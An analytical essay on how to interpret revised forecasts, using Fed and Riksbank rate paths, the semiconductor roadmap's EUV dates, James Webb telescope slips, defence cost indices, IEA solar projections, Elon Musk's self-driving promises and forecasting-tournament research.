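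Yields on US government bonds fell for decades. Hillenbrand (2025), in *The Fed and the Secular Decline in Interest Rates*, found that the whole decline took place in a narrow window around the Fed's meetings, while movements at other times cancelled out. Yields fell when the Fed cut its short-term rate and also when its policymakers lowered their long-run forecasts of that rate, known as dots. If investors had merely been overreacting to the dots, the falls should have reversed later, but they did not.

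A forecast revision could move yields because the Fed has learned something about the economy, for example that the economy can no longer support high interest rates. It could also move them because the Fed has changed its policy plans, for example by deciding to tolerate more inflation. Hillenbrand's result is surprising because economists usually attribute the long decline in yields to forces outside the Fed's control. If they are right, the long-run dots mostly contain news about the economy, since the Fed cannot choose the rate the economy will settle at. The dots for the next year or two reveal more about the Fed's intentions.

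Share prices can help show whether the Fed raised its forecast path for interest rates because the economy is stronger or only because the Fed has become stricter. If the economy is stronger, companies should earn more, which offsets the effect of higher rates on their shares. If the Fed has only become stricter, shares should fall.

A bank's other forecasts can also help explain why it revised its rate path. In July 2014 the Riksbank lowered its rate path for 2016 by a full percentage point but left its forecast for underlying inflation that year at 2.0%. Lower rates normally raise inflation, so if the bank had only become more willing to keep rates low, it should have raised its inflation forecast. The unchanged forecast suggests that it had also become more pessimistic about the underlying economy. This inference is uncertain, because the board chooses the path partly to bring the inflation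 forecast close to 2%.

### The Federal Reserve's doubts about its dots

In 2026 the Fed began to publish less about its intentions. In June its new chairman, Kevin Warsh, submitted no "dot", or interest-rate projection, leaving 18 dots from 19 policymakers (Saphir 2026, *Fed chief Warsh skips rate-path ‘dot,’ launches communications review*). The Fed also dropped forward guidance, meaning hints about future rates, from its statement (Daly 2026, *Fed Scraps Forward Guidance Under Chair Kevin Warsh*).

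The median dot can move when a policymaker stops submitting a forecast, which can look like a revision even if nobody has changed their mind. If nine policymakers expect a rate of 3.5% and ten expect 3.75%, the median is 3.75%. If one of the ten stops submitting, the median falls to 3.625%. New appointments can have the same effect, and readers cannot correct for these changes because the dots are anonymous.

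Hoffman (2026), in *The Fed’s forecasts keep missing, so it may stop making them*, argues that the dot plot is probably more trouble than it is worth. Mahedy (2026), in *Way Too Early Takes on the October FOMC Meeting*, criticizes how Warsh has managed the change but agrees with part of the diagnosis, that officials were "becoming cornered by their publicly released forecasts". If so, the dots partly caused the decisions they were meant to predict. Near-term forecasts would then look more accurate, and officials would revise them more slowly than the news justified.

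Investors still responded to what officials said. The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026) record that the rate path implied by market prices rose notably before the September meeting. Fed staff attributed the rise to policymakers' communications and new inflation data, but did not say how much each contributed.

### Revising a plan

At the end of 2018 Sweden's Riksbank raised its rate to −0.25%, its first rise since July 2011, even though its economic outlook had worsened. The announcement, *Repo rate raised to −0.25 per cent*, cut the bank's 2019 forecasts for growth from 1.9% to 1.5% and for inflation from 2.1% to 1.9%. It also lowered the rate path for 2021 from 1.0% to 0.8%. A weaker economy was a reason to wait, so the rise showed that the bank wanted to get away from negative rates even if that did some harm to the economy. The lower path showed that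 it expected slower rises afterwards, so a reader needs both the decision and the forecasts to understand the bank's intentions.

An outside forecaster who revises an estimate of the interest rate reveals only a change of belief, and others may be able to reach the same conclusion from public data. A central bank's revision also reveals a change of plan, which outsiders cannot observe directly. The bank's revision may therefore be more informative, but its plan depends on conditions it doesn't control, which is why Sweden's central bank kept postponing its planned rate rises. A company that announces a date for its own product is in a similar position, but it may also not know how to build the product. A central bank can always set the rate it said it would, so when it revises its path, it has either changed its view of the economy or decided to act differently.

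## Chip roadmaps and large engineering projects

Large engineering projects usually finish later than promised, and many leave a public record of each revised completion date. This record helps a reader judge whether the latest delay is new information.

### The semiconductor roadmap

Chip makers and their suppliers long planned around a shared forecast, the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS). The ITRS's *Executive Summary* (2011) names its sponsors as industry associations from Europe, Japan, Korea, Taiwan and the United States, and the 2007 edition lists a committee from the same five regions. Working groups of specialists wrote the chapters. About fifty people prepared the 2015 chapter on lithography, the step that prints circuit patterns onto silicon. According to Wurm and Neisser, two of the contributors, new editions came out every two or three years and looked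 fifteen years ahead. The International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS) replaced the ITRS in 2016. The IRDS's *Lithography* (2023) describes its readers as companies, analysts and researchers who need to know how the industry will develop.

The roadmap existed because many firms had to be ready at the same time. A new generation of chips needs new printing machines, masks (the stencils that hold the pattern) and light-sensitive coatings, which different companies make. The roadmap gave the year each generation would enter production, defined as the first shipment from a factory making more than 10,000 units. Machines had to be available a year before that, so each date was partly a forecast and partly a deadline for suppliers.

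The item that slipped most famously is extreme ultraviolet lithography (EUV). The finest pattern a printing machine can make in one pass depends on the wavelength of its light:

half-pitch = k₁ × wavelength / NA

The half-pitch is half the distance between neighbouring lines, NA measures how wide a cone of light the lens gathers, and k₁ depends on the process and cannot go below 0.25 in a single pass. The best conventional machines use 193-nanometre (nm) light and have an NA of 1.35, so with k₁ at 0.28 they can print a half-pitch of 40 nm. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm, which gives a half-pitch of about 11 nm with the same k₁ and an NA of 0.33. But EUV requires a new kind of light source, mirrors instead of lenses, and nearly perfect masks.

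The table follows EUV through the ITRS's *Lithography* chapters from every odd year between 2001 and 2015. The first two chapters give dates for a set of candidate technologies that included EUV. From 2005 the working group considered EUV the most likely of them. The "more likely" date is the year of the chip generation at which the working group expected the switch, or thought older methods would fail.

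| Edition | Earliest date | More likely date | Years until earliest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 2007 | 2010 | 6 |
| 2003 | 2010 | 2013 | 7 |
| 2005 | 2010 | 2013 | 5 |
| 2007 | 2013 | 2016 | 6 |
| 2009 | 2013 | 2016 | 4 |
| 2011 | 2013 | – | 2 |
| 2013 | 2016 | – | 3 |
| 2015 | 2018 | – | 3 |

High-volume production began in 2019, according to Yen's *EUV lithography*. The earliest forecast date had slipped by eleven years over a fourteen-year period. Until 2007 it was always five to seven years away, and then the wait began to shrink.

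The dates for the chips themselves barely moved. In 2001 the working group expected memory chips to reach a half-pitch of 22 nm in 2016. The 2015 edition put them at 24 nm in 2015 and 22 nm in 2017. The group predicted the size of the patterns almost exactly but was wrong about which machines would print them. Manufacturers used the roadmap as a plan, which may have helped make the size predictions accurate.

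EUV was late partly because conventional lithography improved. The 2001 ITRS put 45 nm beyond the reach of conventional light, and the 2003 ITRS moved that limit to 32 nm. Engineers then learned to put water between the lens and the silicon and to build up one pattern in several passes. By 2015 the working group thought that four passes could reach about 10 nm. Someone who watched only the EUV date could have blamed the whole delay on problems with EUV, when some of it came from improvements in the older method.

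Other entries slipped and were then dropped. In 2001 the working group listed machines using 157 nm light as an option for the 65 nm generation, due in 2007. By 2005 it no longer expected anyone to use them. It had already dropped proximity X-ray and ion projection lithography in 2003. EUV is the famous case because it eventually arrived, so its record makes slipping technologies look more dependable than they are.

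### When the dates moved forward

In the late 1990s the roadmap had the opposite problem. The table shows when successive editions expected three chip generations. (The first two editions were American predecessors of the ITRS.)

| Edition | 130 nm | 100 nm | 70 nm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 2004 | 2007 | 2010 |
| 1997 | 2003 | 2006 | 2009 |
| 1999 | 2002 | 2005 | 2008 |
| 2001 | 2001 | 2003 | 2006 |

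Every revision brought the dates closer, probably because companies treated the published date as their competitors' pace and tried to beat it. The 2001 working group complained of "aggressive Roadmap acceleration" and warned that mask makers were falling behind. It correctly expected the pace to slow. A reader who assumed that the 70 nm date would keep getting earlier would have expected the 2003 edition to list 2005 or earlier, but it still listed 2006. The 45 nm date stayed at 2010 in every edition from 2001 to 2009.

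The same institution was therefore too cautious about chip sizes in the 1990s, about right in the 2000s, and too optimistic about EUV throughout. A single bias correction would have been wrong for at least two of these three sets of forecasts.

### Slip rates and the James Webb Space Telescope

A project's slip rate can be turned into a forecast with a chart that project managers call milestone trend analysis. The chart shows the date of each promise on the horizontal axis and the promised date on the vertical axis. The points form a flat line if the project stays on schedule and a rising line if it slips, and the slope of the line is the slip rate, s. A diagonal marks where the promised date equals the date of the promise. The project should finish where its line meets the diagonal.

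The meeting point can also be calculated:

expected wait = stated wait / (1 − s)

With a slip rate of one half, a promised wait of four years becomes eight. The same doubling corrects a source who always predicts half the true wait. As the slip rate approaches one, the expected wait grows without limit. At exactly one, as with Tesla's self-driving promises, the promised date moves back as fast as time passes and never arrives.

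NASA's James Webb Space Telescope is a good test because its launch date moved so often. In 1997 and 1998 NASA planned to launch it in 2007, and in 2000 the planned date was 2009. The table lists later plans and the date at which a straight line through all the plans so far would have met the diagonal. The calculations use whole years, except that they put the 2010 estimate midway between 2015 and 2016.

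| Year of plan | NASA's launch date | Date from the fitted line |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 2010 | 2026 |
| 2003 | 2011 | 2029 |
| 2005 | 2013 | 2037 |
| 2006 | 2014 | 2043 |
| 2008 | 2014 | 2033 |
| 2010 | 2015–16 | 2030 |
| 2011 | 2018 | 2035 |
| 2013 | 2018 | 2033 |
| 2017 | 2019 | 2027 |
| 2018 | 2021 | 2027 |

The telescope launched on 25 December 2021. The line's prediction was closer than NASA's in 2002 and 2003, though only slightly in 2003, when it was eight years too late and NASA's was ten years too early. From 2005 onwards NASA's was closer every time. In 2018 the cartoonist Randall Munroe published a similar fit in his webcomic xkcd, which pointed to late 2026 and was also about five years off.

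When the slip rate s is high, small changes in it move the expected launch date a lot, because the calculation divides by 1 − s. Between 2003 and 2006 the fitted slip rate rose from 0.69 to 0.80, which multiplied the stated wait by about five instead of about three and moved the expected launch from 2029 to 2043. Two or three dates can easily change a fitted slope by 0.11. When the slip rate is above about 0.7, the line mostly shows that the official date is much too early, and the launch date it predicts deserves little trust.

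The line also assumes that the project will go on as before, which this one did not. In 2010 an independent panel blamed the delays on poor budgeting and management, and thought the technical work was sound. NASA replanned in 2011 with more money and more than a year of spare time. The launch date then stayed at 2018 for about six years, when the old slip rate would have moved it back by four years. Since more delay was expected, the unchanged date was good news, and the fitted date moved earlier, from 2035 to 2027. It was still too late because the line gave the old plans as much weight as the new ones.

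The chart also leaves out the possibility of cancellation. In July 2011 a committee of the US House of Representatives proposed ending the telescope's funding. If Congress had agreed, the line would still have had a meeting point, even though the project had been cancelled.

The method did better on EUV. A line through the roadmap's earliest dates met the diagonal at 2064 using the editions up to 2007, at 2027 using those up to 2009, at 2018 or 2019 using those up to 2011, and at 2020 using those up to 2013. The last two estimates were much closer to the actual date than the roadmap's own, which were 2013 and 2016 respectively. But in 2011, the only way to tell that the new line was good and the 2007 line absurd was to notice that the 2007 line's slip rate, 0.9, was close to one.

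### Estimates of final cost

One telescope and one printing technology are too few cases to show how well such methods work in general. Defence contracts provide larger samples, but these cover costs instead of dates.

Contractors on large American defence programmes regularly report how much work they have completed, valued at its budgeted price, and how much they have spent on it. The first figure divided by the second is the cost performance index. Suppose a contract has a budget of $100 million. The contractor has finished work budgeted at $20 million and has spent $25 million, so the index is 0.8. If the rest of the work goes equally badly, the final cost will be

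100 / 0.8 = $125 million

In 1993 David Christensen and Scott Heise studied 155 defence contracts and found that the index usually changed by no more than 0.1 once the work was 20% complete. In the example, the final index would lie between 0.7 and 0.9, and the final cost between $111 million and $143 million. This range is wide, but it excludes the original budget. Christensen also examined 64 completed contracts and found that contractors' own estimates of the final cost were too low on average throughout the work.

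The index helps a reader judge a revision. Suppose the contractor in the example raises her estimate from $100 million to $110 million. She then has $85 million to spend on the remaining $80 million of budgeted work, so she needs an index of 0.94 for the remainder, compared with 0.8 so far. Unless she can point to something that has changed, the revision is in the right direction but covers only about 40% of the likely overrun. If the pattern continues, her estimate will probably rise again, as with economists who move their forecasts in small steps.

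Later researchers doubted that the rule applies widely. In 2008 Kym Henderson and Ofer Zwikael examined projects in several countries, mostly outside American defence, and found that the index often did not settle until the work was about 80% complete. A cumulative average is bound to be fairly steady by then, because most of the data are already in. Defence contracts are large and last for years, so it seems risky to apply the 20% rule to smaller projects.

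An outsider can also ignore a project's own progress and forecast its outcome from how similar projects turned out. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, calls this reference class forecasting. He and two colleagues studied 258 transport projects and found that about nine in ten cost more than planned. The average overrun was 28% overall, 45% for railways and 20% for roads. Guidance Flyvbjerg helped write for Britain's transport department in 2004 therefore recommended adding 40% to a railway's estimated cost to have an even chance of staying within budget, and 57% to have a four-in-five chance.

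Reference class forecasting adjusts an estimate by the typical overrun of similar projects, and it works when there are many finished projects and the bias is stable. It is easy to misuse after an estimate has been revised. Suppose past railways typically cost about 40% more than estimated at approval, and a new railway's estimate has risen from £100 million at approval to £130 million. The comparison with past railways still suggests a final cost of about £140 million. Adding 40% to the revised estimate gives £182 million, which counts most of the overrun twice. Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui have criticised Flyvbjerg's figures on related grounds, arguing that the size of an overrun depends heavily on which early estimate a researcher starts from. Planners should therefore compare estimates made at the same stage.

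A reference class is most useful before work starts, when the project has no record of its own. Once a fifth or more of a large contract is complete, the cost index has the advantage of measuring the project itself. Neither helped much with the Webb telescope, which had few similar projects to compare it with and ran into its worst problems late, during assembly and testing.

### Solar projections that were too low

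The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, made the opposite mistake with solar power. The main scenario in its 2010 *World Energy Outlook*, an annual report, projected that the world would reach 180 gigawatts (GW) of solar panels in 2024. The world reached that figure by about January 2015 and had more than 2,000 GW by the end of 2024.

The IEA raised its projections repeatedly. The table gives approximate figures for 2040 from the main scenario in successive reports.

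| Report | Solar capacity in 2040 | Increase from previous report |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1,100 GW | – |
| 2016 | 1,400 GW | 300 GW |
| 2017 | 2,100 GW | 700 GW |
| 2018 | 2,500 GW | 400 GW |
| 2019 | 3,100 GW | 600 GW |

The upward revisions were far too small. Someone who doubled the 2016 increase would have expected 1,700 GW in 2040, but the world had more than that by 2024.

The IEA stresses that its scenarios are not forecasts, because each shows what would happen under a given set of government policies. Governments did introduce new subsidies and targets, which explains some of the gap but not why the scenarios kept the same shape. The Dutch researcher Auke Hoekstra charted the yearly solar installations projected in each report. Most reports showed installations staying roughly level from the year of publication, while actual installations kept growing. As factories made more panels,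 the price fell by about a fifth for each doubling of total production, and lower prices increased demand.

The revisions therefore added little information beyond the published installation figures. In each new report, the IEA started from a higher level of installations and again assumed that growth would stop. A reader would have done better by multiplying the IEA's revisions than by accepting its projections, and better still by extending the published installation figures. The pattern continued into the 2020s. In its 2023 report the IEA projected about 500 GW of new panels for 2030, but the world installed roughly 550 GW in 2024.

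### Delays with a cause that outsiders could check

The working group was unusually open in the EUV chapters about what was going wrong. In 2009 it named the light source's power as its most prominent concern and called for more than 180 watts. Without enough power, each silicon wafer takes so long to print that the machine cannot pay for itself. The 2011 ITRS repeated both the concern and the figure.

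By 2013 laboratories had reported EUV light sources of 40 to 55 watts, but nobody had reported using one in the field, and a pilot machine was printing two or three wafers an hour. The power still had to rise at least threefold to meet the requirement, so the group's own evidence cast doubt on its date of 2016. In 2015 the working group reported that customers were printing several hundred wafers a day for weeks at a time. The machines were available for use 55% to 60% of the time, and their manufacturer, ASML, expected more than 70% early in 2016. The group also said that EUV would be ready for production in 2018 only if it came close to manufacturing standards for defects during 2016.

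The working group had blamed the light source for years while the date kept slipping, so naming the cause did not make a new date credible. The 2015 date was more credible because the group could point to working machines, and production began only a year later than the group expected. A reader who still applied the old slip rate would have added more than three years to the 2015 date.

Forecasts for maskless lithography, which writes patterns directly with beams of electrons, lacked such evidence. In four consecutive editions, from 2001 to 2007, the working group described the technology as "currently in the research phase", in almost the same sentence each time. In 2013 the group expected pilot machines in 2016. By 2015 the earliest date for production had moved to 2021. The five-year gap between the two dates was more realistic than before, but nobody had yet demonstrated a pilot machine.

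An outside review board also examined the causes of the Webb telescope's last long delay. It found in 2018 that workers had damaged valves by cleaning them with the wrong solvent, and that fasteners had come loose from the sunshield during a vibration test. The board estimated that human errors had delayed the project by about a year and a half and added $600 million to its cost. NASA adopted the board's recommended launch date of March 2021. The telescope launched nine months after that date, and the pandemic caused much of that delay. The line through NASA's earlier promised launch dates, which used no knowledge of the valves or the sunshield, still gave 2027.

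## Tesla's self-driving promises

The wait for EUV lithography eventually shrank, but Elon Musk's predicted date for self-driving cars has been about a year away since 2018. Musk runs the carmaker Tesla, which has sold software called Full Self-Driving (FSD) since 2016. Drivers still have to watch the road while using it. "Unsupervised" FSD would remove that requirement, and Musk has predicted a date for it, or for something close to it, every year since 2014.

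### A date that moves with the calendar

The table lists one statement from each year, mostly from interviews, earnings calls and company events. A promise for "this year" or "next year" is dated to the end of that year.

| Said in | What Musk expected | Date | Wait in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Complete autonomy in about two years | December 2017 | 2.0 |
| June 2016 | Complete autonomy in under two years | June 2018 | 2.0 |
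| May 2017 | Drivers able to sleep at the wheel in about two years | May 2019 | 2.0 |
| November 2018 | Full self-driving next year | End of 2019 | 1.2 |
| April 2019 | Robotaxis next year | End of 2020 | 1.7 |
| July 2020 | The basic functions of full autonomy this year | End of 2020 | 0.5 |
| January 2021 | Cars more reliable than a human driver this year | End of 2021 | 0.9 |
| April 2022 | Cars as capable as a human driver this year | End of 2022 | 0.7 |
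| July 2023 | Full self-driving later this year | End of 2023 | 0.5 |
| October 2024 | Unsupervised cars in Texas and California next year | End of 2025 | 1.2 |
| April 2025 | Sleeping passengers in many US cities this year | End of 2025 | 0.7 |
| December 2026 | Unsupervised driving everywhere on Earth next year | End of 2027 | 1.1 |

Over eleven years, the predicted date slipped by ten. A straight line fitted to all twelve statements has a slip rate of 0.89, and a line fitted to the nine since November 2018 has a slip rate of 0.97. Choosing a different statement from the same year would shift some dates by up to a year. The promises also differ a little, since "basic functions" is weaker than a car in which the passenger can sleep, but all twelve describe a car that drives itself.

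When Musk promised self-driving "next year" in November 2018, he meant 2019. The same words in December 2026 would mean 2027, so anyone who compares only the wording misses an eight-year delay. Whether he says "this year" or "next year" mostly reflects the month in which he is speaking. The end of "this year" was eleven months away when he spoke in January 2021, and the end of "next year" was fourteen months away in November 2018.

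The delays were also easy to predict. A reader who assumed each time that Musk would repeat his previous wait would have missed his next date by less than six months on average, and some of that error comes from his habit of naming the end of a year. Once she subtracts the expected drift of one year per year, almost nothing is left of the delays. Similarly, the likelihood ratio used earlier for "sell" ratings is close to one here, because Musk said "next year" or "this year" whether or not the cars were nearly ready.

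An answer such as "five years" would have been informative. Musk came closest to giving one in October 2014, when he expected driverless cars by 2023. A year later he said 2018. That five-year revision is the largest surprise in his record, though the 2018 date covered only the technology, so some of the gap may be time he had allowed for regulators. The revision made his forecast less accurate, since 2023 was already too early, and every date he gave over the next seven years was earlier than that.

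### When a constant wait is honest

A slip rate of one does not prove that a forecaster is dishonest or careless. Suppose an event that has not yet happened has the same chance, p, of arriving in each year, and let E be the expected wait. One year always passes. After it, with probability 1 − p, the event still has not come and the forecaster is back where she started, with an expected wait of E. So

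E = 1 + (1 − p) × E

and therefore

E = 1 / p

The formula does not depend on the calendar year, so if p is 0.2, she will say "five years" every year until the event happens.

Her revisions still average zero. At the start of 2020 she expects the event at the start of 2025. With probability 0.8 it doesn't happen that year, and at the start of 2021 she expects it at the start of 2026, one year later than before. With probability 0.2 it arrives by the start of 2021, four years earlier than she expected.

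0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0

In general, a likely delay of one year balances an unlikely gain of 1/p − 1 years. Someone who looks at her record before the event happens will see only the delays, and may wrongly think she is far too optimistic.

Counting arrivals can tell the two apart. If she says "five years" about many separate events, about a fifth of those still outstanding should arrive each year. A single event gives a weaker test, but a long enough wait can still be informative. Musk's average wait in the table is 1.2 years. He spoke at all times of year, so the continuous version of the formula is more convenient. It gives a chance of e^(−t/1.2) that nothing arrives for t years. Tesla first carried passengers without a safety monitor in January 2026, about ten years after the first statement in the table. If a steady chance of arrival had justified his dates, the probability of so long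 a wait would have been about one in 4,500. For someone who had said "five years" throughout, it would have been about 13%.

An honest forecaster is also rarely sure of p. Suppose she thinks p is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.1, so her expected wait is six years. Each year that passes without the event makes the lower value more likely. Her expected wait rises to 7.1 years after one such year and 8.8 after three, so her predicted date should slip by more than a year per year unless something encouraging happens. Musk's predicted wait instead fell from two years to about one. Tesla did make progress in that time, and in November 2022 it opened a test version of FSD to every North American customer who had bought it, but Musk's next dates were no more accurate.

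Perhaps Musk names the earliest date he can imagine, in which case the average is the wrong standard. He admitted in October 2024 that he tends to be a little optimistic about time frames. Naming the earliest date would make him more honest, but it wouldn't make his dates more useful. It also fits poorly with his statement in February 2019 that he was certain.

### What he gained by saying it

Tesla's share price has depended heavily on these promises. The shares soared in the second half of 2025, largely because of Musk's talk about AI and robotics, even though the company probably sold fewer cars than a year earlier, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla Sales Outlook Darkens Despite Musk’s Self-Driving Euphoria* (2026). That November, shareholders approved a pay award for Musk that depends partly on raising Tesla's market value from about $1.1 trillion to $8.5 trillion and partly on having a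 million robotaxis in service, EVwire reported.

Musk has faced little penalty for missing his self-driving dates. Investors sued over them in 2023, and a judge dismissed the case the following year, accepting Tesla's argument that the statements were "corporate puffery", or vague optimism. A forecaster who gains from early dates and faces little penalty for missing them has no reason to revise them until he has to.

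### Steps that outsiders could check

In January 2025 Musk made a more specific forecast, saying that Tesla would launch an unsupervised service in Austin, Texas, by June (Fortune, 2025). Such detail alone does not make a forecast credible. In 2016 he had promised a hands-off drive from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in early 2018 he said it was three to six months away, but it never took place. But the 2025 forecast had supporting evidence, because Tesla had already disclosed that employees in California had been hailing supervised cars through an app since early 2024.

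The Austin service opened on time, on 22 June 2025, but it was not the unsupervised service Tesla had promised. A safety monitor sat in the front passenger seat of every car, within reach of a button that stopped it, and only invited customers could ride.

After that, removing the monitor was better evidence of what Tesla believed than a forecast date. Monitors are expensive, so a company that trusted its cars would want to remove them, but removing them too soon is risky. Musk told investors in July 2026 that injuring even one person would make headlines worldwide and prompt regulators to act against the company, according to a transcript on AllMind.

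In November 2025, while Tesla was still using monitors, Musk told shareholders that owners using FSD had one crash per 4.92 million miles, against an American average of one per 700,000 (Tesla North's *Tesla 2025 Annual Shareholder Meeting*, 2025). The figure for owners measures the car with an attentive driver, so Tesla's use of monitors was better evidence of how the car performed alone.

Tesla removed the safety drivers from its robotaxis gradually. Musk had said in September 2025 that there should be none by the end of the year. By the October earnings call, the target had narrowed to parts of Austin (transcript in Statementdog's *特斯拉 (TSLA) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿*). The first rides without monitors came on 22 January 2026, three weeks late. In August, Bonk (2026) reported in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* that the whole Austin fleet seemed to be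 running without them.

Other measures then rose quickly:

- **Cities.** Driverless service reached Dallas and Houston in April, Miami, Orlando and Tampa in July, and Fort Worth and San Antonio in November.
- **Miles.** The fleet had driven 380,000 unsupervised miles by late July and more than a million by 3 September, according to James (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*. By December Tesla's count was 10 million (新浪汽车's *特斯拉股东大会*, 2026). The total has doubled about once a month.
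- **Registrations.** Tesla had about 420 robotaxis in Texas in early September and 1,958 on the state's register of driverless vehicles on 4 December. The register shows which cars may operate, and some of them may be parked.

The miles are Tesla's own figures, but a state agency keeps the register and anyone can try to hail a car in San Antonio.

The permits Tesla has not obtained are also informative. In the San Francisco Bay Area, every robotaxi still has a safety driver. *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* (Lambert, 2026) attributes this to Tesla's reluctance to give California the data it requires from cars with more autonomy. The Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals, also faces a federal obstacle, because American rules generally require a brake pedal. Manufacturers can apply for an exemption covering up to 2,500 vehicles,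 but Tesla instead certified that its cars complied (Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Musk*, a German agency report). The federal safety regulator has opened an audit, so the growth in registrations could stop for reasons unrelated to how well the cars drive.

### Narrower promises

Tesla's promises about the size of the service also shrank. In July 2025 Musk expected to offer autonomous rides to about half the US population by the end of the year (Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Robotaxis Are Nowhere Near Musk’s Outlandish Vision*, 2026). In October he expected to offer them in eight to ten metropolitan areas. This reduction ran against his interests and deserved more attention than any of the dates he gave. The smaller target was also wrong, but the error was small enough for the forecast to be useful. The table compares this and other recent promises with where things stood in early December 2026.

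| Promise | Made in | Due by | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxis for half the US population | July 2025 | End of 2025 | Parts of eight metropolitan areas in two states |
| Eight to ten metropolitan areas | October 2025 | End of 2025 | Eight without safety drivers, the last added in November 2026 |
| No safety drivers in parts of Austin | October 2025 | End of 2025 | Done in January 2026 |
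| Hundreds of thousands of driverless Teslas | May 2025 | End of 2026 | About 2,000 registered in Texas |
| Owners able to add their cars to the fleet | July 2025 | End of 2026 | Now due in the second quarter of 2027 |
| Dozens of major cities | January 2026 | End of 2026 | Eight |

The May 2025 promise comes from AP News' *Musk vows to put hundreds of thousands of self-driving Teslas* (2025). A month earlier, Musk had predicted millions. The last row shows that he raised his target again three months after cutting it to eight to ten areas. A reader would have done well to trust the lower figure.

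Over fifteen months, the promised date for owners' cars slipped from the end of 2026 to mid-2027. The slip rate of about 0.4 is far below the rate for full autonomy, although two dates are too few to rely on. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, gave the new date on the October 2026 earnings call and also narrowed the promise. Lambert reports that owners will at first add their cars to a fleet that Tesla manages, so the cars will drive unsupervised only where its robotaxis already operate. On the same call, Tesla skipped a question about upgrading cars with an older computer, which was one of the five most popular among shareholders (Lambert's *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*, 2026). Tesla had said in 2016 that all its new cars had the hardware they needed to drive themselves.

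### The promise for 2027

At the shareholder meeting on 3 December 2026, Musk said he was 99% confident that unsupervised driving would work "everywhere on Earth next year". Given his record, the 99% adds no information. The promise is also hard to check because it covered only whether the software would work and left its availability to regulators.

Those approvals have also been slipping. In January 2026 he expected Europe and China to approve the supervised version of FSD in February. In December he hoped for both approvals by the end of the month (刘 (2026), in *特斯拉股东大会划重点*), so the expected date had moved back ten months in a little over ten months, though nine EU countries had approved it by the autumn.

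Ehsan (2026), in *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere*, describes how Musk became more cautious later in the same meeting. Minutes after he told shareholders that the software would soon work everywhere, an investor asked him about owning a Cybercab. Musk conceded that Tesla had been slow to sell them and said he expected the company to keep the vast majority. Cybercabs run only inside mapped zones, so a private owner could not drive one anywhere else.

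Musk said that Las Vegas and Arizona would come next. Tesla added seven driverless areas in 2026, and at that pace it would have about fifteen by the end of 2027. That estimate may be too low, because Tesla's miles and registrations are growing much faster than the number of cities it serves. Waymo, Google's sister company and the market leader, already provides more than 500,000 rides a week in about a dozen American cities.

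## Independent forecasters: tournaments and AI timelines

Elon Musk gains when investors believe an early date, whether or not Tesla meets it. People who enter forecasting tournaments have nothing to sell and improve their rank mostly by being right, so their revisions should be closer to honest changes of mind. But those revisions are noisy, and independent forecasters of AI have also been biased, some expecting too little progress and some too much.

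### How accurate forecasters revise

Much of the evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team whose volunteers forecast world events in a tournament that American intelligence agencies sponsored from 2011 to 2015. One question asked whether Serbia would become a candidate for European Union membership by the end of 2011. Volunteers gave a probability and could change it until the question closed.

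Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, studied 515 of the volunteers and 481 questions. They split each person's questions at random into two halves, measured how the person revised on one half, and scored accuracy on the other with the Brier score, a squared error that runs from 0 (perfect) to 2. The average volunteer made two forecasts per question and moved by 20 percentage points. The table gives the average score of four groups, divided at the median size and frequency of changes.

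| | Frequent changes | Infrequent changes |
|---|---|---|
| Small changes | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Large changes | 0.37 | 0.43 |

The size and frequency of revisions seem to matter for different reasons. People who made small changes were already more accurate in their first forecasts, so they had less to correct. People who made frequent revisions started out no more accurate than others but ended up more accurate, and they clicked on more links to news stories. Re-entering an unchanged forecast was associated with slightly lower accuracy.

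When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated the last forecasts as if every change had been smaller, the scores got worse by up to 4%. Making every change 20–30% larger improved them by 0.3%. The median volunteer would have done best with changes 10% larger, so a reader could have used a typical revision almost unadjusted, whereas revisions to the inflation consensus had to be multiplied by about 2.2.

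Revision habits were also stable. The correlation between the two halves was 0.98 for frequency and 0.79 for size, compared with 0.75 for accuracy. A reader can therefore learn something about a forecaster's skill years before the outcome is known, which is useful for questions about future technology. Atanasov and colleagues warn that the pattern may not hold where news comes in a few large pieces, as in drug trials. AI may be another such case, since much of its news comes with new model releases.

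### Too much movement, mostly noise

Augenblick and Rabin's test of whether people change their minds too much doesn't require knowing what they should have believed. It compares movement, the sum of the squared changes in a probability, with the fall in uncertainty. Uncertainty is p × (1 − p), where p is the probability, so it is largest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a rational forecaster, the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

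The earlier example of someone tracking the chance of two heads illustrates this. Her uncertainty starts at 0.25 × 0.75, or 3/16. If the first coin lands tails, the chance drops to 0% and stays there, so the movement is 1/16. If it lands heads, the chance rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, so the movement is 1/16 + 1/4, or 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, the same as the initial uncertainty.

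Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 of the tournament's forecasters and nearly 300 events. The forecasts moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. Forecasters who revised too much on one event tended to do so on others. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair passed the test after the researchers removed very rapid changes that looked like trading noise.

A modest amount of noise is enough to produce a 20% excess. Suppose an event starts at 50% and a volunteer makes two forecasts before the outcome is known. If each forecast contains a random error with a standard deviation of about 11 points, the movement, including the final jump to 0% or 100%, will be 20% too large. Noise also helps reconcile the excess movement with the finding that changes were slightly too small, because a forecaster can respond too cautiously to news and still add random error to every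 forecast.

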